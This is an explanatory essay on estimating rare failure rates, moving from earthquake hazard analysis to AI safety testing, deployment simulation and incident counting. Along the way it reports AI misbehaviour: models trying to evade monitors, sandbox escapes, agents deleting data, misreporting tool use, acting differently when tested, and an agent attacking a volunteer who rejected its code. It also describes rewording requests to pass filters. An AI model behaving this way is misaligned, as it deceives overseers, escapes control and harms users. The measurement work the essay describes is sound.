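At L'Aquila, the authorities could have moved people out of their homes while the danger was higher than usual. *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009) had already outlined a way to decide whether to do this, by combining a short-term forecast with data on local soil and buildings to estimate deaths and damage, then applying the cost-loss rule.

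The following year, the same three researchers applied this method to the disaster. *When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective. The small earthquakes had raised the risk at L'Aquila, but not enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings. The researchers recommended that future plans concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

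*Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) reached a different answer by changing the forecast. Standard short-term models let the number of earthquakes vary but keep b fixed, usually at a regional average. In laboratory experiments, rock under growing stress produces a larger share of bigger fractures before it fails, which lowers b. Gulia and colleagues found that b also fell at L'Aquila, from 1.0 to 0.66 in the last week before the disaster.

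This greatly changes the forecast because the relation spans five units of magnitude, from the smallest earthquakes in the catalogue (1.3) to the one that struck (6.3). At the usual value of b = 1, one earthquake in 10^5, or 100,000, should reach 6.3, compared with one in 10^3.3, or about 2,000, at b = 0.66, which is 50 times as many. Just before the disaster, small earthquakes were occurring at a rate of about nine a day, so the chance of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake within a day was about 0.01% with b = 1 and 0.45% with b = 0.66.

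Gulia and colleagues valued a life at $1 million and considered evacuations costing $20, $50 or $500 per person per day. At $50, leaving home pays if it removes a risk of death greater than one in 20,000 that day. Dividing this figure by the chance of the earthquake gives the share of a building's occupants that the earthquake would have to kill for evacuation to be worthwhile:

| Basis of the forecast | Chance that day | Evacuation at $20 | At $50 | At $500 |
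|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0.0002% | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| More frequent small earthquakes | 0.01% | 20% | 50% | never pays |
| More frequent, with b = 0.66 | 0.45% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 11% |

(The table considers only deaths in one size of earthquake. Gulia and colleagues used a fuller model of shaking and casualties.)

The earthquake killed about one person for every 200 it displaced. At that death rate, a $50 evacuation of everybody would not have been worth the money even on the highest forecast, but evacuating buildings with at least three times that death rate would have been. Gulia and colleagues looked only at the most vulnerable buildings, those with walls of dry stone, clay, adobe or mud, and found that three days before the earthquake the risk in them became high enough to justify a $50 evacuation.

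However, Gulia and colleagues chose this case after the disaster, and they estimated b from only 100 earthquakes at a time. Given their stated error of 0.05 in b, the final forecast could be anywhere from about 0.25% to 0.8%. The fall in b was well outside the usual variation in Italy during those years, so chance is a less likely explanation, but that does not show how often b falls like this without a large earthquake following. They say the model needs testing on many other sequences, including ones without a large earthquake, and then on future ones, before anyone considers using it in a crisis.

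Even if the model is right, an authority that ordered evacuations at these odds would be wrong on more than 99% of evacuation days. The $50 a day may not cover the harm from repeated false alarms. In January 2013, people in the Italian town of Barga left their homes after an official warning, and BBC News' *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) reported that some thought authorities had become too quick to order evacuations.

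The two studies disagree about the forecast, but the case for starting with the weakest buildings holds whichever is right. Strengthening them also protects their occupants from earthquakes that come without warning, as most of the large Italian ones did.

### The dispute over hazard maps

Estimates of long-term rates can also be badly wrong. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's Tohoku coast sent a tsunami over 10-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) compares the event with the official forecasts. Government scientists had put the chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off part of this coast at 99% within 30 years. Yet their 2010 map gave the affected area less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking strong enough to make it hard to stay standing (known in Japan as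 "6-lower"). That rate is less than once in 30,000 years, but shaking at this level occurred within two years of the map.

The mapmakers had divided the undersea fault into segments and assumed that the segments would not break together. Five of them did, releasing about 150 times as much energy as the expected earthquake. The assumption fitted an older theory that magnitude 9 earthquakes happen only where young sections of the Earth's crust sink quickly beneath others. Such earthquakes occur less than once a decade worldwide, and the theory relied on measurements that were reliable only from about 1950, so seismologists had mistaken the largest known earthquake in each place for the largest possible one.

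The mapmakers had not yet fully taken into account the better evidence available. An earthquake off Sumatra had contradicted the theory in 2004, and geologists had found traces of a huge tsunami that struck Tohoku in 869. Some villages had old stone tablets warning people not to build below a certain height.

Stein and Friedrich (2014) give two more examples. The 2010 earthquake that killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti happened on a fault that a 2001 map had marked as low hazard. A 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, shook the ground harder than had been forecast for the next 10,000 years. Stein and Friedrich complain that governments use these maps to make expensive decisions although nobody has tested the maps objectively.

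Geller had already called for Japan to discard its map and the method behind it, citing as evidence that the Japanese earthquakes that had killed ten or more people since 1979 had struck places with relatively low official probabilities. In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied that the critics had misunderstood the method and confused where earthquakes occur with calculations of how hard the ground will shake. They also warned that abandoning the method would have important consequences for the engineers who depend on it.

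The reply is fair about the list of deadly earthquakes, because deaths depend on how many people live nearby, how well they have built and whether a tsunami follows, and a map of shaking shows none of these. It does not answer the other examples, because the shaking itself exceeded the forecast in Tohoku, Haiti and Christchurch.

But even an accurate map should produce a few surprises. If 1,000 separate regions each have a one-in-10,000 chance a year of extreme shaking, one of them should experience it about every ten years, and critics who look only at that region will conclude that the map has failed. A fairer test would count all the places on the map. If the map shows the level of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, about 10% of the places should exceed their level in that time. Even this test is weak for a single country, because one earthquake shakes many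 neighbouring places at once, which is another case of a common cause.

Stein and colleagues propose keeping the hazard maps, but showing the uncertainty on each one and checking whether it performs better than a map that assigns the same hazard everywhere. Jordan and colleagues describe a stricter test for forecasting models, in which independent centres score each model on later earthquakes and its developers can no longer adjust it. Aftershock forecasts have done well when tested on later events. At L'Aquila, Italian seismologists issued one every 24 hours from the day after the main earthquake, and they tracked the aftershocks reliably. Maps covering 50 years or more will take much longer to check.

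Mulargia and colleagues go further and want to scrap hazard analysis. They argue that its standard models contradict what seismologists know, since earthquakes cluster and do not recur on a regular cycle. Analysts often delete aftershocks from their records to make the Poisson model fit, although aftershocks also destroy buildings. Their more fundamental objection is that a past frequency is not a probability unless a random process produced it. Counting how often a die lands on two reveals the probability of a two because dice behave randomly, but Mulargia and colleagues see no evidence that faults do.

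They also think the method survives partly because it protects its users. Seismologists supply rates, a computer produces an apparently objective number, and nobody has to take responsibility if the number is wrong.

Mulargia and colleagues are persuasive about the false precision of the numbers, but less persuasive about getting rid of them. They accept that societies will keep building in earthquake zones and that somebody must choose how much shaking each structure must survive. They suggest shared responsibility, honest statements of uncertainty and perhaps the precautionary principle, but none of these gives the engineer a number. Their most practical suggestion is to begin with the weakness of individual buildings, which analysts can assess without knowing when an earthquake will come. Van Stiphout and colleagues made a similar recommendation, using the kind of analysis that Mulargia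 and colleagues reject.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Faults change slowly, over geological time, so engineers can use centuries of earthquakes to design for the next 50 years. An AI developer may replace its model within months, so a return period of 2,475 years would mean little. Each release can also remove old flaws and introduce new ones. The developer can still use a failure rate per run, but only for the same version in similar use.

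AI failures also increase with use. If the invented company handles ten times as many runs at the same failure rate, it will have ten times as many serious failures. To keep them at ten a month, a regulator would have to make the company cut its failure rate per run by 90%. A growing city on a fault loses more in each earthquake, and Jordan and colleagues warn that risk is rising quickly in many regions for this reason, but the city's growth does not make earthquakes more frequent.

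Earthquakes do not adapt to safeguards, but people who misuse AI can keep rewording a request until it passes a filter, and some of the models in the Axios report tried to get around their monitors. The share of losses that an AI safeguard prevents may therefore fall after its release, even if the developer measured it correctly beforehand. The nearest equivalent in earthquake practice is that people may take fewer precautions when they feel protected. The Japanese city of Kamaishi had a $1.6 billion breakwater, which collapsed when the tsunami hit. Of the 935 people who died there, many had time to leave after the warning but stayed because they believed they were safe.

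In other ways, AI developers are much better off than seismologists. Anthropic could rerun its research model from the same point and count how often it backed off, but nobody can repeat the week before the L'Aquila earthquake to see how often it ends in disaster. Lilek (2017), in *Assessing How Well Earthquake Hazard Maps Work*, contrasts seismologists with meteorologists, who can check their models every day. For common failures, a large AI company is closer to the meteorologists. The philosophical objection to hazard analysis is also weaker here. A language model's output really is random, so repeated runs of the same prompt estimate a probability, although what users will ask next month is not random in the same way.

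For the largest failures, the advantage mostly disappears. Seismologists can extend the Gutenberg-Richter relation from small earthquakes to large ones because it has held in many regions for decades. AI has no established equivalent, and a company that treated the worst incident in its records as the worst possible one would repeat the mistake made at Tohoku. Pooling records of serious incidents across AI companies may help, provided that the companies count incidents and exposure in the same way. Mulargia and colleagues point out that testing the theory of regular earthquake cycles on one fault zone could take centuries, whereas ten years of data were enough when researchers combined zones around the world.

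Developers can also repair the source of the danger, while engineers can only prepare buildings for earthquakes. If the invented company finds the flaw behind half its failures, it may be able to fix every copy of the model in a day, whereas a city needs decades to replace its weak buildings. But a bad update can reach every customer just as quickly. Offline backups are more like a building code because they also limit damage from flaws that nobody has found.

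## Measuring failure rates before release

A developer can measure a failure rate before release by running the model as many times as the budget allows and counting the failures. This works well for common failures, such as the sandbox escapes that Claude Opus 5.5 attempted in 1.5% of certain runs. When failures are rare, most tests will produce none, and the developer has to work out how much a test without failures shows about the failure rate.

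### What a clean test proves

Suppose a company runs a new model n times without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would contain a failure, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

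The hypothetical company's agents fail seriously once in a million runs, so it would need about three million runs without a serious failure to show that a new model is no worse. A model exactly as good as the old one would have only a 5% chance of achieving this, and even a model ten times safer would have only a 74% chance.

Measuring the rate takes even more runs than bounding it. An estimate based on k failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs at the company's rate. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, Yang and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 billion runs.

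Real safety tests include far fewer runs than a widely used model performs after release. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. That result puts an upper bound of about one in 930 on the failure rate. At ten million runs a month, a failure rate at that bound would produce more than 10,000 failures each month.

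The bound also assumes that the test runs are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as real use. Suppose the company reaches three million runs by trying 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each, and that one prompt in 100,000 always causes a failure. The test has a 97% chance of missing every such prompt. If it does, the company would conclude that its failure rate is below one in a million when it is one in 100,000.

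Trying many prompts once each causes the opposite problem, because it can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When each model answered once, using its most probable words, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

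Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes may explain some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The actual judge was probably more accurate, since it flagged so few of Olmo's answers. But measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate requires a judge that wrongly flags fewer than one answer in a million, or people to check everything it flags.

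### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

A clean test contains more information than the zero in its results, because some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled response will show the unwanted behaviour. They convert this probability, p, into a score,

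ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they extend the line to the point where S = 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

This has the same form as the Gutenberg-Richter relation, with the score in place of an earthquake's magnitude. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, one of which gives a straight line here.

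If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Logarithm (base 10) of the highest probability | Highest probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −2.7 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
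| 100,000 | −1.8 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.2 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failures, although the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would fail about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the share was 72%. The average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off, although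 the probabilities were mostly tiny.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues also sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold, which is encouraging because sampled responses are closer to what users see.

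*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the method usually overestimates. When the tail is straight, the average error depends only on how many top scores the developer uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. For nearly any choice a developer would make, including ten scores and a deployment a hundred times larger than the test, the forecast is too high on average. This is partly because the forecast divides by a slope fitted to a few noisy points, and a slope that is too shallow raises the forecast more than one that is too steep by the same amount lowers it.

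The bias is reassuring only if the test contains every important kind of prompt. If one prompt in 20,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary prompts doesn't account for the dangerous kind, so the forecast can be far too low. Japan's forecasters made a similar mistake before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

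Even a perfect forecast of this type gives only the level that one prompt in n exceeds. The chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%, so the forecast is not an upper limit. A developer who wanted a safety margin would have to forecast for a deployment much larger than the real one.

Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed real conversations with chatbots and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly with the kind of score and the size of the test. To address this, they train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. At first, this training often made models predictable by increasing many of their risks, so Schwarzer and Niekum blocked any update that would raise the risk on a task. The revised training greatly reduced forecast errors in a game about keeping a password secret and in a small navigation task, but both are much simpler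 than real use.

### Making failures more frequent

A developer with access to a model's inner workings can alter it so that it fails more often, count the failures, and correct for the alteration afterwards. The standard technique for this is importance sampling. It gives each failure a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If N runs of the altered model produce failures y₁, y₂ and so on, the estimated failure rate of the original is

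(1/N) × Σ p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where p is the original model's probability of producing that output and q is the altered model's. For example, suppose the original model produces a certain dangerous command once in a million runs and the altered model produces it once in ten. A thousand runs of the altered model will contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimate will be close to one in a million. Counting directly would take 100 million runs to collect as many failures.

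The hard part is finding a good alteration. Angell and colleagues shift the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the sample weights from varying too much, they also blend the altered model with the original or switch back to the original partway through a response. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

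Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could also test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B from about one in eight million to 28%. They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the highest risk among the rest, with good results. But both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests, so this was easier than forecasting the risk from new kinds of request.

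Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains the model towards behaviour that is related to the failure but easier to measure, and penalises changes that move the model too far from the original. It does not need examples of the failure itself, which may be impossible to collect if it is rare enough. For instance, to estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, a developer could train it towards issuing delete commands. The developer would still count only the runs that ended in a real deletion.

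The tests covered more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a particular word in a text, because their probabilities could be calculated accurately by other means. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than direct counting, with training included. However, the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a safety failure by a large agent is as easy to amplify as the appearance of a word.

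Other researchers alter the model so that it fails more often, then extrapolate back to the original. Pernice and Aranguri blended the token probabilities of a small Qwen model with those of a version that no longer refused harmful requests. As the blend moved towards the original, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line, which they extended to estimate the original model's rate. This let them identify the requests that the original model would occasionally answer, using up to 30 times fewer runs than direct counting.

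Reichherzer and colleagues estimate a model's failure rate by reversing the effect of safety training. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after the training, then shift them in the opposite direction until failures are common. In their first example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model writes code to compare two secret passwords, and fails if the time the code takes could reveal something about them. About 1,000 runs of the altered model produced 124 failures. From the token probabilities in those failures, the researchers can also calculate how quickly the failure rate changes as the alteration weakens, so they need only one batch of runs to extrapolate to the original model's failure rate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, which was sometimes only a few in 100,000.

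These savings are not directly comparable, because direct counting needs more runs as failures become rarer. All of the methods are also less reliable when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the dangerous command in the earlier example has a second form, which both models produce nine times in a million runs. The true failure rate is now ten in a million. But a thousand runs of the altered model will almost always contain only the first form, and the estimate will be one in a million. In about one test in 110, the second form will appear with a weight of 1, and the estimate will jump to about one in 1,000. The average over many tests is correct, but nearly every test is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

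Reichherzer and colleagues found this problem when they moved to longer programs, which can be insecure in several ways. The table gives five of their 12 results, with each estimate divided by the rate from direct counting, so that 1 is a perfect score:

| Share of the original's failures that the altered model also produced | Reweighting | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
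| 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

Reweighting did better when the altered model reproduced most of the original's failures, and extrapolation did better when it did not. But the developer can learn the numbers in the first column only by counting the original's failures, which is the laborious work these methods are meant to avoid. Yang and colleagues also warn that weights can look stable because the altered model has missed an important kind of failure. The two estimates can therefore agree and both be wrong, though a large disagreement between them is still a useful warning.

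Most outside auditors cannot use these methods because they have no access to the weights or full token probabilities of the leading models. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) needs only a model's responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, makes small changes to them and repeats. This can break a one-in-a-million event into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The paper applies the method to excessively long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Because the prompts come from an artificial process, the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

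### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to forecast failure rates by making the test prompts as realistic as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations with an existing model, remove the model's last response and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checks real conversations, so the company can see how accurate the forecast was.

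The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

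For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They expected the simulation to predict better than a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2, but it did not. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistically significant improvement (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis had put the simulation slightly ahead, until the researchers discovered that they had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

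The large correlation is therefore less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times more common than others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change. The individual results vary much more, as these examples show:

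| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. The simulation forecast that this would become much rarer, but it became three times more common. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

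The simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. This makes the simulation more useful than its average score suggests, because developers most need to know about changes. But before release, a developer cannot tell which categories have changed by that much.

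Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, more than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since corrected one suspected cause, the use of different software to generate the responses. Only forecasts for later releases can show how much this helps.

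Simulation has two further advantages over conventional tests. First, it can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. An automated search of simulated conversations found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, although the search came only after release. Second, simulated conversations are hard for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a conventional test will underestimate its failure rate, however many runs it includes.

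Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation. With 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the public data also correctly showed which would misbehave less often. That rate is better than chance but too low to rank models confidently.

Even realistic simulations can miss rare failures if the sample is too small. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a million simulated conversations each had the invented company's failure rate, they would contain one serious failure on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. Even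 then, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 responses.

### Severe failures by agents

Failure rates are harder to measure for agents, because their runs are long and expensive. The shortest run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 hours. Three million runs of 10 hours would take about 3,400 years one after another, although a large company could run many at once.

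Importance sampling also becomes less reliable on long runs. A run's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small differences between the original and altered models compound. If the original gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than the altered model does, the weight is about 21,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

Extrapolation avoids this problem, but the developer must estimate a failure probability for each task, usually by repeating it many times. The closest Jones and colleagues came to testing agents was asking multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere. They acknowledge that a model's answers may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

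Simulating an agent's work also requires simulating its tools, because letting an unreleased model use real files, websites and other tools could cause the harm that the developer wants to measure. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer tell the simulated runs from real ones. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions. These results suggest that the simulated tools were realistic, but the experiment did not test a forecast for a new model.

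Old sessions also contain only the tools, permissions and mistakes that existed at the time. Replaying sessions that lacked the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents could not have shown how the models would respond to it.

A developer can still measure parts of a severe failure separately. Suppose the invented company's agents try to delete a customer's database once in 10,000 runs, and a permission check fails to stop one attempt in 100. A million runs in a sandbox would produce about 100 attempts, and 10,000 staged attempts would produce about 100 failures of the check. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one complete failure in a million runs, with a standard error of about 14%. Counting complete failures directly would take about 50 million runs to reach the same precision. The method works only if the staged attempts resemble real ones and, as in the example of the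 faulty backups, the steps fail independently.

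## Counting failures in deployed systems

Once a model is in use, its developer can count real failures instead of staging them. Outsiders mostly learn of the failures that somebody reports, and the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported.

Suppose the invented company triples its runs in a year and halves its failure rate, while its customers become somewhat readier to go public:

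| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 120 million | 360 million | × 3 |
| Serious failures per million runs | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Serious failures | 120 | 180 | × 1.5 |
| Share reported publicly | 25% | 33% | × 1.33 |
| Public reports | 30 | 60 | × 2 |

Each run is now half as likely to fail, but anyone who counted only reports would think the risk had doubled. Dividing the reports by the number of runs would partly correct this, but it would show a fall of a third instead of a half, because a larger share of failures now becomes public.

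Growth this fast is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the computing capacity available to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, although it expects the pace to slow. If the invented company's use had grown as quickly at a constant failure rate, its serious failures would have risen from 10 a month to 46, or from one every three days to one every 16 hours.

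Computing capacity is only a rough guide to exposure, because some chips may sit idle and agents may use extra capacity for longer runs rather than more runs.

### What public databases record

The two best-known public collections draw mainly on news reports. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which in October 2025 held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds cases automatically. It uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

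Journalists cover only some failures, and they prefer new or shocking ones. Atherton of the AI Incident Database told TIME that recorded incidents have risen partly because the media are scrutinizing AI more closely, and that news reports worldwide cover only a fraction of the harm people experience.

The collections also count different things. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. They also list as an open problem whether a failure repeated across many users is one incident or many. The answer can greatly change a total. In August 2026, the OECD monitor filed more than 300 cases collected by a British project as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

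*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks news-based incident records against mandatory collision reports from California. The state requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. In the years both sources cover, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, and the AI Incident Database recorded no more than four incidents a month.

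The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, and allowing for delays in reporting raised the correlation no higher than 0.20. If news reports followed the underlying risk, the counts should rise and fall together, even if they differed in size because few newspapers would cover a scraped bumper.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, but mileage records show that the cars drove much further, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the true rate may not have changed.

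Because such data will remain poor, Abraham and colleagues propose to borrow a method from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies could not measure infections precisely, so they classified the state of the outbreak and matched their measures to it. Experts would do the same for each type of AI incident, using six phases:

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case |
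| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | The number of cases grows faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare, mitigated | Few, mild cases, with working controls |

The matching measures range from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

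Statistical rules alone did not assign these phases reliably. When Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to the news-based records and to California's, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. They conclude that experts have to interpret the data, and show how an expert could use the news reports to work out when driverless cars expanded in California.

The demonstration assumes that no company makes its cars more dangerous over time, so it can detect an increase in driving but not in the risk per mile, which is what a regulator most needs to know. The statistical rules have a similar weakness. They placed driverless cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025 because companies were putting more cars on the road, although that phase by definition requires incidents to grow faster than use.

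### Cases collected from social media

An agent that deletes one user's files rarely makes the news, but the user may complain online. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for such complaints on the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The Observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

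Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method and its first results in *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intended, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They first searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat, and found 3.39 million between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

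A cheap AI model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to prefer an innocent explanation when in doubt, and 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 incidents.

Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, meaning that scheming or something like it was the more likely explanation, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered code to a widely used software project and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

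Claude's scores agreed well with human scores on a trial set of 52 posts, slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to measure the small error rate that matters here. If Claude wrongly scored one in 400 of the 183,420 posts 5 or more, those mistakes would account for about half of the 895.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion of AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use of agents could explain it, as could users getting better at posting convincing evidence.

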